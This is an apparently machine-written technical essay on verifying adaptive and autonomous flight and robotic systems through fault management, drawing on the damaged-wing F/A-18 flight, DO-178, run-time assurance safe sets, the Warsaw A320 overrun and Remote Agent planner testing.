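# Verifying adaptive, autonomous and non-deterministic flight and robotic systems through fault management

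## Why adaptive and autonomous systems resist full specification

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. Aviation software safety depends on engineers specifying the correct behaviour, writing the code, and checking it against the specification before anyone relies on it. This practice suits some newer flight controllers and robots poorly because they change during operation, choose their own actions, or have several acceptable responses to the same situation, so nobody can specify in advance everything they should do. Fault management offers another route to assurance. Engineers specify what would count as harm, then build the system to detect and tolerate harmful behaviour, so that the worst outcome is reduced performance rather than the loss of the aircraft or mission.

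In April 2008, engineers from the avionics company Rockwell Collins deliberately ejected most of the right wing of an unmanned, sub-scale F/A-18 fighter jet flying over Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. DARPA (2008), the US defence research agency behind the programme, announced that the aircraft recovered within seconds and landed itself. According to flight data in *Damage Tolerant Flight Control Systems for Unmanned Aircraft* (Gavrilets, 2008), the jet lost its right aileron and 60 per cent of the wing's area moment, a measure that weights each patch of wing by its distance from the fuselage. One adaptive layer regained control in about a second by using the attitude of the whole airframe to steer. A slower layer compared the aircraft's response with a model of how the intact aircraft should respond, and over about a minute adjusted the controller's gains, which set how strongly it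 reacts to errors. It raised one gain by 40 per cent, and the spread of the roll error fell from 4.1 to 2.4 degrees.

One landing is weak evidence of how the next will go. In Gavrilets's simulations, which varied the wind and turbulence, every aircraft survived 20 per cent damage but only 90 per cent survived 30 per cent damage. Later flights still tested greater damage, and Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins reaches new heights in UAV damage tolerance flight testing* describes a safe landing after 80 per cent of the right wing was ejected.

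Such a controller is awkward to approve because no engineer chose the 40 per cent figure. The right gain depends on how much wing is left, and *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) points out that a list of every upset, jammed surface and degree of damage would be infinite. If designers could write that list, they could store a suitable gain for each entry and would not need a controller that learns.

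### Adaptive, autonomous, non-deterministic

These three words often appear together, sometimes with only a slash between them, but they name separate properties.

An adaptive system changes its own parameters or structure during operation in response to what it measures. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), distinguishes adaptive systems by their use of active feedback. Many autopilots instead use gain scheduling, looking up their gains in a stored table according to airspeed and altitude. Their behaviour changes in flight, but they are not adaptive in this sense, because engineers worked out every entry beforehand and can test each one as an ordinary fixed controller. A neural network that is trained before delivery and then frozen is a learned component, but it does not adapt in service either.

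An autonomous system pursues goals within delegated limits with little or no human direction, a definition adapted from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics white paper *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025). The white paper also makes clear that machine learning is only one way to achieve autonomy. NASA (2021) contrasts autonomy with automation, which follows preplanned instructions. A lander on a distant moon needs autonomy because radio signals take too long for a controller on Earth to intervene, and hand-written rules might provide all the autonomy it needs.

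A non-deterministic system is one whose output nobody can predict exactly from the inputs its tester controls. Adaptation does not imply this. The rule that adjusts a gain $\theta$ in a controller like the jet's can be as plain as

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\gamma\, e(t)\, \phi(t)$$

where $e$ is the gap between the aircraft's response and the model's, $\phi$ is the signal that the gain multiplies, and $\gamma$ sets the learning speed. There is no randomness in it. Start from the same $\theta$, replay the same signals, and the same gain comes out. Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, notes that designers can keep an adaptive controller deterministic by, for example, fixing its initial weights instead of drawing them at random. The example controller that Wilkinson and colleagues analysed was deterministic too,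 given a full account of its starting state.

A route planner whose code never changes can still be non-deterministic. If it searches on several processor threads that share memory, the threads may access that memory in a different order on each run, so the program can pass through different internal states and sometimes return a different result. Given the same map, it might return a safe route north of a hill on one run and a safe route south of it on the next. This planner is not adaptive, and whether it is autonomous depends on whether a person has to approve the route.

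Whether an adaptive controller is deterministic depends on which inputs its tester controls. It is deterministic on the bench if the tester can load any learned gain into it, but not if the tester can only fly the aircraft, because the gain then depends on the whole history of $e$ and $\phi$, including the effects of gusts.

### How DO-178 ties code to requirements

Engineers usually pair verification with validation. Jacklin uses "verification" to mean showing that the code does what its designers intended, and "validation" to mean showing that the finished software meets the real requirements. Software can pass verification and still fail validation, most commonly because the requirements were incomplete or badly defined. The work takes a long time even for conventional designs. NASA estimates that on a typical spacecraft project, design takes about 20 per cent of the time, and planning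 and carrying out verification and validation takes the rest.

The association RTCA publishes DO-178, the reference document for airborne software. Version B dates from 1992 and version C from 2011. The FAA accepts other means of compliance in principle, but as of 2008 nobody had defined any, so developers treated the DO-178 guidance as a requirement.

Developers break the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, break those into low-level requirements, write source code for each, and compile it. They must be able to trace every link between these stages in both directions. Tracing from requirements to code shows that each requirement was implemented, while tracing back exposes code with no corresponding requirement, which reviewers treat as possible unintended function. Tests are based on the requirements, and each has an expected result fixed in advance. Coverage analysis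 then checks whether the tests exercised every statement, every branch and, for the most critical software, every condition that can by itself change a decision.

Suppose a low-level requirement for a conventional autopilot is to multiply the roll error by the stored gain for the current airspeed. With an error of 5 degrees and a stored gain of 0.6, the expected aileron command is 3 degrees, and a test can check the output against that number. In the adaptive version, the gain is $\theta$, which changes as the system learns, so the tester can't specify the expected command in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues make the general point that learned parameters take real values, so they have infinitely many possible values even within a limited range, and that the exact state at any moment has evolved through learning and is unobservable.

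Code coverage can look complete even when the tests have tried few of the values a system might learn. The first test runs the line of code that multiplies the error by $\theta$, so the coverage tool reports that line as covered, though the test has tried only one value of $\theta$. A useful measure would show how much of the space of learned values the tests had explored. Wilkinson and colleagues went through the DO-178 objectives one by one for their example controller and found no such measure. They also found it hard to bound the worst-case use of processor time and memory, since that too can depend on what the system has learned. Other objectives, such as conformance to coding standards, looked no harder to meet than usual.

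The sources appear to disagree about whether traceability is harder for adaptive software. Jacklin sorts the guidance into 25 topics and marks only six as harder, including requirements, performance requirements and test cases, but not the traceability document. Wilkinson and colleagues do count traceability as a difficulty. They can both be right. A developer can write "adjust the gains to reduce tracking error", link the sentence to the adaptation code, and submit a complete trace. But the trace no longer shows that the code contains all the intended behaviour and nothing else, because most of the behaviour will arise in flight.

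Some developers told Jacklin that existing methods could satisfy every guideline. Jacklin replied that they could produce the documents, but that the standard contains no measure of whether those documents are adequate, and that no certified adaptive controller existed for comparison. Ten years later, Nguyen reported that there was still no adaptive flight control software certified for commercial airspace, and observed that DO-178C requires correct and complete requirements. The requirements for a learning controller are deliberately incomplete, so they do not meet that condition.

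Wilkinson and colleagues are more hopeful. They think the existing framework can cope if engineers specify properties of the whole system instead of its outputs: that the adaptation remains stable, that it converges in time, that each learned parameter stays within a known range, and that the system detects any breach and falls back. Engineers would then prove as much as possible by analysis and rely less on testing. The plan is sensible, but parts of it need tools that do not exist. Nguyen knew of no formal method that could verify convergence to the correct parameters within a given time. *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet, 2010) describes the changes in neural-network controllers that learn in flight as highly nonlinear and hard or impossible to analyse with standard techniques.

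### Three billion hours

The objection to building trust in a system through flight testing, without a specification, is arithmetical and applies to all software, adaptive or not.

The most quoted target for civil transport aircraft is fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. This figure formally excludes software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider that exclusion unreasonable wherever engineers quantify the other risks. They also show that the target is less extreme than it looks. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

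Suppose a program fails with probability $p$ on each input and receives $K$ inputs an hour. It survives $T$ hours with probability $(1-p)^{KT}$, which for small $p$ is almost exactly $e^{-\lambda T}$, where $\lambda = Kp$ is the failure rate per hour. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, build their case on this model. To claim a rate below $10^{-9}$ with 95 per cent confidence after a test without failures, the test must be long enough that a program sitting exactly at $10^{-9}$ would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through it:

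$$e^{-10^{-9}\,T} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-9}} \approx 3 \times 10^{9} \text{ hours}$$

That is about 342,000 years for one aircraft. The same formula gives the price of more modest claims.

| Failure rate to rule out (per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | Ten aircraft flying day and night |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | 12 days |
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 3.4 years |
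| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 342 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 34,200 years |

A single failure during testing makes the required test even longer. Bayesian statistics doesn't help much either. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who has no prior knowledge of the system's reliability and sees $t_0$ hours without failure should assign a probability of $t_0/(t_0+t)$ to the system lasting another $t$ hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and the observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours to give it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

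Ten thousand computers, each running simulations a thousand times faster than real time, would log three billion hours in under two weeks. But the result would hold only for the simulated world, and the sampled situations would have to match real operation statistically. Nobody has aerodynamic data good enough to do this for a jet with a torn wing.

Adaptation makes this problem worse because the calculation assumes that $p$ stays constant, and an adaptive controller changes $p$ whenever it learns. Butler and Finelli note that if $p$ varies, testers must estimate it separately for each point in the mission, with the system in a representative state each time. Hours flown before the wing came off are evidence about a controller with different gains on an intact aircraft.

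### From specifying outputs to bounding them

The US National Research Council reached a similar impasse when it drew up a research agenda for civil aviation. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) lists eight high-priority projects, four of them as the most urgent and most difficult. One of those four is to develop methods to "characterize and bound" the behaviour of adaptive and non-deterministic systems over their complete life cycle. The committee divided the job into four tasks:

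- mathematical models that go beyond linear approximations with normally distributed uncertainty;
- performance criteria such as stability, robustness and resilience, in a form that designers and testers can both use;
- methods beyond input-output testing, since extra computing power cannot keep pace with the exponential growth in possible behaviours and configurations;
- an account of how humans now limit the behaviour of such systems, and of how machines could take over that role.

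Pilots help keep present-day automation safe by noticing when something looks wrong, which they can do without a complete specification. The National Research Council expected a growing need for autonomous monitoring as machines take over human functions. In 2025, AIAA still named safety assurance as one of the two most critical gaps in autonomous aerospace research.

To bound behaviour, engineers need a vocabulary for what goes wrong. The standard one comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, which defines an error as a wrong internal state, a fault as its cause, and a failure as the resulting loss of required service. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes a chain in which a fault becomes active and produces an error, the error propagates until it causes a failure, and that failure can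 act as a fault in the next system. In a learning controller, this could happen even if every line of code is correct. Electrical noise on a roll sensor (the fault) could make a gain drift to a harmful value (the error), so that the aircraft no longer holds its bank angle (the failure).

Fault management is the set of functions that prevent, detect, diagnose, contain and respond to faults. It is a discipline of its own in spaceflight. *Technical Reference Suite Addressing Challenges of Providing Assurance for Fault Management Architectural Design* (Fitz, 2017) describes its purpose as handling deviations from mission objectives. Engineers often build it as fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR).

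The central proposal is to apply fault management to the adaptive or autonomous function itself. Clark (2013) calls exhaustive offline testing of such algorithms an impossible task. Engineers therefore treat harmful behaviour as a fault, whatever its cause, and verify that the system detects it in time and survives it, rather than trying to prove every output correct. They still need a specification, but it is much smaller and covers only the limits the vehicle must never cross, the monitor that watches them, and the response when the vehicle approaches one. The best-known form of this approach is run-time assurance, in which a verified fallback controller takes over from an unverified one.

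The Aberdeen jet shows both the appeal of the idea and its hardest case. When the engineers briefly switched off the fast adaptive layer during the flight, the damaged aircraft rolled to a 90-degree bank and began to lose height. A monitor could detect that danger without being given the correct gain. Responding safely would be harder, because the adaptive layer was keeping the aircraft in the air, and a simple controller verified for an intact F/A-18 might well have been unable to fly the damaged one.

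## Deciding what counts as acceptable behaviour

A monitor can detect trouble like that of the damaged Aberdeen jet only if engineers have defined danger before the flight, in numbers it can compare with sensor readings. They start with the losses they refuse to accept and work back to limits on the aircraft's state. Together, these limits form a partial specification.

### From losses to limits

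*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) works through this exercise for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network trained by trial and error in simulation would fly one aircraft, the wingman, into formation behind a lead aircraft flown by a human pilot. A run-time assurance system would keep the wingman from hitting the lead or leaving the test range, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

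The method first lists accidents, usually in order of priority. An accident is any loss that the people responsible would find unacceptable. For Have Leash, the accidents are, in descending order, death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and mission failure. The method then lists hazards, which are conditions that can lead to a loss in unfavourable surroundings. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint.

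| Hazard | Losses it can lead to | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Too little separation from aircraft or terrain | People, property, aircraft | Keep the minimum separation |
| Loss of control | People, property, aircraft | Maintain control |
| Exit from the allowed airspace | People, property, aircraft, airspace | Stay inside it |
| Excessively aggressive manoeuvre | People, property, aircraft | Stay within pilot and structural limits |
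| Loss of test data before download | Mission | Store the data until download |
| Failure to carry out planned operations | Mission | Carry them out |

The last step turns a constraint into an inequality. If $p_W$ and $p_L$ are the positions of the wingman and the lead, and $r$ is the minimum separation, the first row becomes

$$\varphi(x) = \lVert p_W - p_L \rVert - r \ge 0$$

where $x$ is the state, the list of positions, speeds and other quantities that describe the situation at one moment. A monitor can evaluate $\varphi$ without any information about what the neural network is trying to do.

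No single formula captures "maintain control", so on the test aircraft, limits on quantities such as angle of attack, sideslip, roll rate and load factor would approximate it. Some conditions are dangerous only if they last. An aircraft may cross the lead aircraft's jet wash quickly without harm, but staying in it wears out the airframe and can lead to loss of control. Hobbs and colleagues made four such conditions "soft" constraints. The network would be trained to avoid violating them, and the safety pilot would watch for violations in flight, but no automatic system would strictly enforce them.

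### Ranking the losses

The usual order of priority is life, the vehicle, the mission and then performance. Engineers need an order because they cannot verify everything with equal effort, and because the system needs a rule for choosing between two limits if they conflict in an emergency.

Civil aviation grades failures by their effects. The FAA's *AC 25.1309 1B*, an advisory circular on system safety, has five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. In the European wording that Bentley (2024) gives, a minor failure condition would not significantly reduce safety and calls only for actions well within the crew's capabilities. Sofema Aviation Services (2023), a training firm, notes that "catastrophic" used to mean anything that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, but now means multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

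This scale measures danger to people, so it only partly matches a ranking by loss. An airliner that turns back and lands safely has completely failed its mission, but the failure that made it turn back may count as minor. A drone with no one aboard that crashes in an uninhabited desert cannot cause multiple fatalities, though its owner may consider the loss a disaster.

The numerical target for the worst class also carries an assumption about who is flying. Harper, in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, retraces the argument for $10^{-9}$ per hour. Large aircraft had about one fatal accident per million flying hours, system failures caused about a tenth of them, and regulators assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred failure conditions that could cause an accident:

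$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

Human error, weather and other outside factors accounted for the remaining nine tenths. Harper points out that this division leaves the pilots responsible for all interaction between the aircraft and its surroundings. An autonomous system takes over part of that work, so some errors that used to count as human would become system failures. Harper leaves open whether anyone could claim $10^{-9}$ for autonomous behaviour.

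A function is safety-critical if its failure can harm people, and mission-critical if its failure can make the mission fail. A deep-space probe endangers nobody, but AIAA argues that the length and cost of its mission call for much the same level of assurance as a safety-critical system. A reconnaissance drone's most valuable product is data, so losing the data may be worse than losing the drone. In some military missions, sacrificing the vehicle is acceptable if the objectives are met, and commanders may even prefer a destroyed vehicle to a captured one.

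Changing the ranking changes the limits. A drone that has to come back must satisfy

$$\text{fuel on board} - \text{fuel needed to get home} \ge 0$$

and for a one-way mission the designer deletes that line. The same autopilot in the same state then has a fault on one mission and none on the other. The choice of fallback changes too. Circling while waiting for radio contact is a common safe mode for an uncrewed aircraft, though it risks running out of fuel, and AIAA rules it out for crewed flights and for contested airspace.

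The ranks are linked. Hobbs and colleagues keep mission failure on the Have Leash list partly because pilots would have to repeat a failed test and face its risk again.

### The constraint set and the safe set

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the mathematics that turns a list of limits into something a monitor can use. If there are $M$ limits, the constraint set $C_A$ contains every state that satisfies all of them at this moment:

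$$C_A = \{x : \varphi_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, M\}$$

A system in this set may leave it a second later. For example, a wingman that must stay at least 30 metres from the lead may be 31 metres away but closing too fast to turn away in time.

The missing idea is forward invariance. A set $S$ is forward invariant under a given controller if a system that starts in $S$ never leaves it:

$$x(t_0) \in S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in S \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_0$$

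A safe set $C_S$ is a part of the constraint set that is forward invariant under an available controller, so it depends on both the controller and the vehicle. The viability kernel is the largest such set that any controller could achieve within the physical limits of the motors, brakes and control surfaces. If a vehicle's state is inside the constraint set but outside the kernel, the vehicle has not yet violated a constraint, but no controller can prevent it from eventually doing so.

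Take a vehicle heading for a wall at 20 m/s with brakes that can slow it by at most 5 m/s². Let $d$ be its distance from the wall, $v$ its speed towards it and $a$ the maximum braking. The only limit is $d \ge 0$. Stopping takes $v^2/2a = 400/10 = 40$ metres, so for a vehicle moving towards the wall the viability kernel is the set of states with

$$h(d, v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2a} \ge 0$$

| Distance at which full braking starts | $h$ | Outcome |
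|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 m | Stops 20 m short |
| 40 m | 0 | Stops at the wall |
| 30 m | −10 m | Hits the wall at 10 m/s |
| 20 m | −20 m | Hits the wall at 14 m/s |
| 10 m | −30 m | Hits the wall at 17 m/s |

The limit $d \ge 0$ holds in every row when braking starts. If the vehicle passes the 40-metre mark without slowing, a collision is certain, but a monitor that checked only $d$ would report nothing until the impact two seconds later.

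To confirm that the kernel is forward invariant, suppose the brakes apply some deceleration $u$ between 0 and $a$. The distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed at rate $u$, so

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v + \frac{v\,u}{a} = -v\left(1 - \frac{u}{a}\right)$$

Under full braking $u = a$ and $h$ stays constant, so a vehicle on the boundary stays on it until it comes to rest at the wall. Gentler braking makes $h$ fall. This is an instance of Nagumo's theorem, by which (given some smoothness) a set is forward invariant exactly when the controller keeps $h$ from decreasing wherever $h = 0$, so engineers only have to check the boundary. A real monitor would have to act before the 40-metre mark to allow for its own delay.

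Now suppose the verified fallback controller brakes at only 2.5 m/s². Its safe set ends at 80 metres, while the viability kernel still ends at 40. Between 40 and 80 metres, the vehicle could stop in time with a better controller but not with the one on board. If the floor is wet and even full braking gives only 2 m/s², the stopping distance is 100 metres and both calculated boundaries are wrong. The 5 m/s² in the formula is an assumption about the brakes, tyres and floor, and checking the algebra won't test it.

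### What the designer gives up

Safety limits do not measure how well a system performs its task. A parked vehicle never violates the wall limit, and a wingman that flew to the far corner of the test range and circled there would satisfy both the separation limit and the geofence. For Have Leash, Hobbs and colleagues therefore had to define success separately, as staying within a set distance of the assigned formation position for a minimum time. The run-time assurance system would not enforce this criterion.

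Designers can also specify performance without demanding perfection. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (Morse, Araiza-Illan et al., 2016) uses the example of a home robot serving a person with memory loss, whose movements are modelled as random. The robot should move slowly but also serve the person quickly, and these goals conflict. The paper replaces a single requirement with six caps on speed and ten on serving time, which combine to give 60 specifications. A model checker, a program that explores the reachable states of a model, then calculates the chance of success under each specification, assuming the worst starting state and the best choice of actions. The designer looks for the strictest specification that reaches the required probability. Often there are several, and somebody has to choose between them, because neither "speed 2, time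 4" nor "speed 4, time 2", for example, is stricter overall.

The other drawback is that a monitor may forbid states from which the system could still recover. Outside simple cases the viability kernel is hard to calculate, so engineers use a smaller set that they can prove safe. In one example from Hobbs and colleagues, a system's position and speed must each stay between −1 and 1, and its acceleration cannot exceed 1. The viability kernel covers about 92 per cent of the permitted states. The ellipse they can prove safe with their chosen controller covers about 69 per cent, so a monitor enforcing it would forbid about a quarter of the recoverable states. In the wall example, if a designer cautiously assumes braking of 2.5 m/s² when the vehicle can manage 5 m/s², the permitted speed at 10 metres from the wall falls from 10 m/s to about 7 m/s.

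Too much caution can even reduce safety. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolls the jet level and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground. Its developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection. The developers therefore used pilots' judgement to set part of the boundary between acceptable and unnecessary recoveries. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, the developers decided that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still prevent a collision.

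### Whether a boundary is easier to write

Hobbs and colleagues argue that verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the controller changes. For example, the formula for keeping a vehicle clear of a wall is the same whether a student or a neural network is driving.

In practice, though, boundaries need exceptions. The same tutorial gives a selection of 20 generalised requirements for Auto GCAS, and only three of them fall under preventing collisions. Others state that the system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at an excessively high angle of attack, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Somebody had to think of each exception, and no procedure shows when the list is complete. Jacklin's objection to listing every kind of damage also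 applies here, on a smaller scale.

In *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems*, an interview with Muehlhauser, Johann Schumann, a software engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, assumes that any reasonably complex software has at least as many bugs in its specification as in its code. In Schumann's experience, a logical formula longer than five lines very likely contains a bug. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they matter for fault management because a monitor proven to match its specification will reproduce any mistakes in that specification.

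Short formulas can be wrong too. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues gives a one-line rule that hands control to the backup controller when $h(x) \ge \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. According to the surrounding text, the backup should act near the boundary, where $h$ is close to zero. The printed rule instead uses the backup throughout the safe interior and the unverified controller near the boundary. A reader can correct the inequality from the context, but a computer would execute it as printed.

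A boundary on acceptable behaviour is usually shorter than a full specification and easier for people to review. However, each line is no more likely to be correct, and a mistake in the boundary disables the part of the system meant to catch mistakes.

### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

An Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw even though its braking logic worked as written. An airliner slows on the ground using wheel brakes, spoilers (panels that rise from the wings and cut their lift) and reversers that direct engine thrust forwards. Fully deploying the spoilers or reversers in the air could cause a crash, so the software allowed them only on the ground, and someone had to define "on the ground" in terms of sensor readings.

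The Polish Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions for activating the spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. The spoilers needed either a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on the shock absorber of each main landing gear or wheel speeds above 72 knots on both. The reversers needed both shock absorbers compressed, and the wheel brakes needed a wheel speed above 80 per cent of a computed reference.

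The crew had been warned of wind shear (a sudden change of wind) and came in fast, with one wing low to counter an expected crosswind, but they had a strong tailwind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers stayed shut until then, and the pilots could not override the logic that controlled them. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the left gear registered contact. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died.

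When the left gear registered, after the nine-second delay, the aircraft was moving at 154 knots (79 m/s) with 1,275 metres of runway left. At the average deceleration it went on to achieve, about 2.1 m/s², the stopping formula gives a distance of $79^2/4.2$, or nearly 1,500 metres. The aircraft was therefore already outside its safe set while still on the runway.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, worked out why the conditions failed. At 149 knots the wings still carried about 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight. That left about 9 tonnes on the wheels, and the two shock absorbers together needed more than 12. Even a wings-level landing would have had a delay of about four seconds. The wheel-speed condition was meant as an alternative, but the tyres skimmed on standing water and did not spin up, partly because the excess speed left so little weight on them.

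A better condition might have prevented the accident, but only narrowly. Airbus's A330 and A340 needed only one main gear and the nose gear on the ground. Leyman writes that this rule would have stopped the aircraft 2,510 metres from the start of the runway, but in Leyman's table that figure also assumes that the tyres gripped. With only the rule changed, the aircraft would have stopped at 2,745 metres, out of the 2,830 that Leyman counts as available. Removing only the excess airspeed would have stopped it slightly sooner, at 2,700 metres. These figures come from a model that relies on estimated aerodynamic data. The commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes and the design of the braking logic second, and it recommended that Airbus study an emergency override.

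Harper denies that the logic was flawed. Braking with the weight unevenly spread can send an aircraft off the side of the runway, which at high speed is as bad as running off the end, so Harper considers the delay correct. According to the commission, however, the load condition governed the spoilers and reversers rather than the wheel brakes. This weakens Harper's argument, because the spoilers would have pushed the aircraft down onto its wheels.

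Leyman found that the logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots in wind shear, which left a margin of 8 knots, but Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, which left 3. This crew was 29 knots above the normal approach speed as it came in to land.

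## Checking outputs when several answers are plausible

The Warsaw logic had to settle a yes-or-no question with one right answer. Planners, diagnosis engines and vision systems produce schedules, explanations and descriptions of a street, and several different outputs may be good enough. A conventional test fixes the expected result in advance, so it fails good answers that differ from that result. For example, if the tester wrote down "photograph the asteroid, then turn to Earth" and the planner turns to Earth first, with time for both, the test fails although the plan is sound.

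Two faults can also produce identical sensor readings, which makes diagnosis harder. To check learned perception, a tester can label stored images by hand, but two people will draw slightly different outlines around the same pedestrian, and a robot in operation has no labels.

### Testing a planner without an answer key

In 1999, Remote Agent became the first artificially intelligent agent to control a NASA spacecraft, Deep Space 1. Its planner turned goals into a timetable of activities, which the spacecraft carried out without anyone reviewing it first. In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) explain how they tested the planner. It had billions of possible inputs and outputs, and its search used a random seed to make some choices, so they could not specify a single correct plan for each test.

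The team wrote requirements in formal logic. A typical requirement had the form "if activity A is in the plan, then activity B is too, and the two have a given relation in time". A program loaded each plan into a database and checked it against these requirements. Some requirements were generated automatically from the planner's model of the spacecraft, and showed only whether the planner obeyed that model. To find mistakes in the model, the team wrote a second, smaller set of requirements, which spacecraft engineers reviewed in English.

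The test suite had 289 cases and took about six work-weeks to run and analyse. Testing and development turned up 193 bugs, including 51 that concerned incorrect plans and 33 that concerned failures to produce a plan in time. The planner showed no faults in flight, although another part of Remote Agent froze. Smith and colleagues do not call the method foolproof. The requirements could have been incomplete. The engineers had also approved English sentences while the computer checked logical formulas, so an error in translating one into the other could have gone unnoticed.

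### Finding an answer and checking one

An acceptance check tests whether an output is good enough to use, without knowing the single best output. It is most useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Schumann gives the example of prime factors: finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The program that searches can be large and unverified, provided that a small verified program checks every result. Schumann's team used the same method for theorem provers, which are too large to verify, by passing their proofs to a simple proof checker.

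Multiplication alone is an incomplete check, however, because 1 × 8,051 also passes. The checker must also confirm that each factor is prime, which takes more work but, for large numbers, still far less than finding the factors.

This asymmetry holds only partly for plans. A program can check a finished plan quickly, but if the planner returns nothing, there is no plan to check. Smith and colleagues point out that deciding whether an arbitrary set of goals is achievable is at least as hard as planning. On board, a missing plan was tolerable because the spacecraft could idle indefinitely.

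Perception is harder to check, because confirming that the road ahead is empty takes roughly the same skill as seeing that it is empty. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour guarding learned components with simpler systems, but concede that in a self-driving car the guard often needs machine learning to perceive other vehicles. They suggest layers, in which simpler guards check the guards that use learning. A simple guard could reject a pedestrian who appears to move 20 metres in a tenth of a second, but it would not detect a pedestrian whom the vision system had missed altogether.

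### Recovery blocks

An acceptance check is of little use in flight unless the system responds when a result fails it. In a recovery block, a program runs a primary routine and applies an acceptance check to the result. If the result fails, or the routine crashes or runs out of time, the computer restores the variables that the routine changed and runs an alternative. If every alternative fails, the block fails, and any larger block around it tries its own alternative.

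Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, developed a version for flight-control computers under a NASA contract. The alternatives don't have to be equally good. In one example, a program must add an item to a sequence. If two methods fail, the next alternative drops the item and issues a warning, and the last resort is an empty sequence with a stronger warning. All of them must pass the same check, which tests only whether the sequence is consistent. NASA staff suggested a use closer to fault management, in which engineers keep an old, simple and thoroughly verified flight-control routine as the alternative and use newer versions, with a smoother ride or better fuel economy, as the primary.

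Restoring variables does not undo a thruster firing, so the check has to run before the output reaches the hardware.

The report also includes an example of how such checks go wrong. A sorting routine passes its acceptance check if the output is in order and has the same sum as the input. Melliar-Smith chose the sum to avoid having to confirm that the items were the same ones. Given the list 3, 1, 2, a broken routine that returned 2, 2, 2 would pass.

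How much a recovery block helps depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose that a routine produces an error through an ordinary coding slip with probability $f$, and that the check misses such an error with probability $g$. Suppose also that a misunderstanding of the design, shared by every alternative and by the check, produces an error with probability $F$. For small probabilities and a single block, Melliar-Smith's analysis reduces to

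$$P_{\text{without}} \approx f + F, \qquad P_{\text{with}} \approx g f + F$$

where $P$ is the chance of an undetected error. A third or fourth alternative hardly changes the result, because a wrong answer that passes the check never triggers them. With illustrative numbers, $g = 0.01$ and $F = 10^{-6}$:

| Software | $f$ | Without the block | With the block | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly written | $10^{-4}$ | $1.01 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | About 50 times |
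| Heavily tested | $10^{-7}$ | $1.10 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.001 \times 10^{-6}$ | About 1.1 times |

Flight-control software belongs in the second row. Testing removes most coding slips but leaves the shared misunderstandings, so Melliar-Smith concluded that recovery blocks alone could not meet the reliability requirements for flight control. The report also doubts that checking only whether an output is acceptable would make $g$ small enough. A check loose enough to accept several good answers can also accept some bad ones.

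### Comparing an output with another output

Two outputs together can reveal a fault even when nobody can tell whether either one is correct. In metamorphic testing, a tester runs a program, changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, runs the program again and checks whether the two outputs are related as expected. For example, a tester may not know $\sin(1.3)$ to ten digits, but $\sin(\pi - x) = \sin(x)$ for every $x$, so a sine routine should return the same value for $1.3$ and $\pi - 1.3$, apart from rounding.

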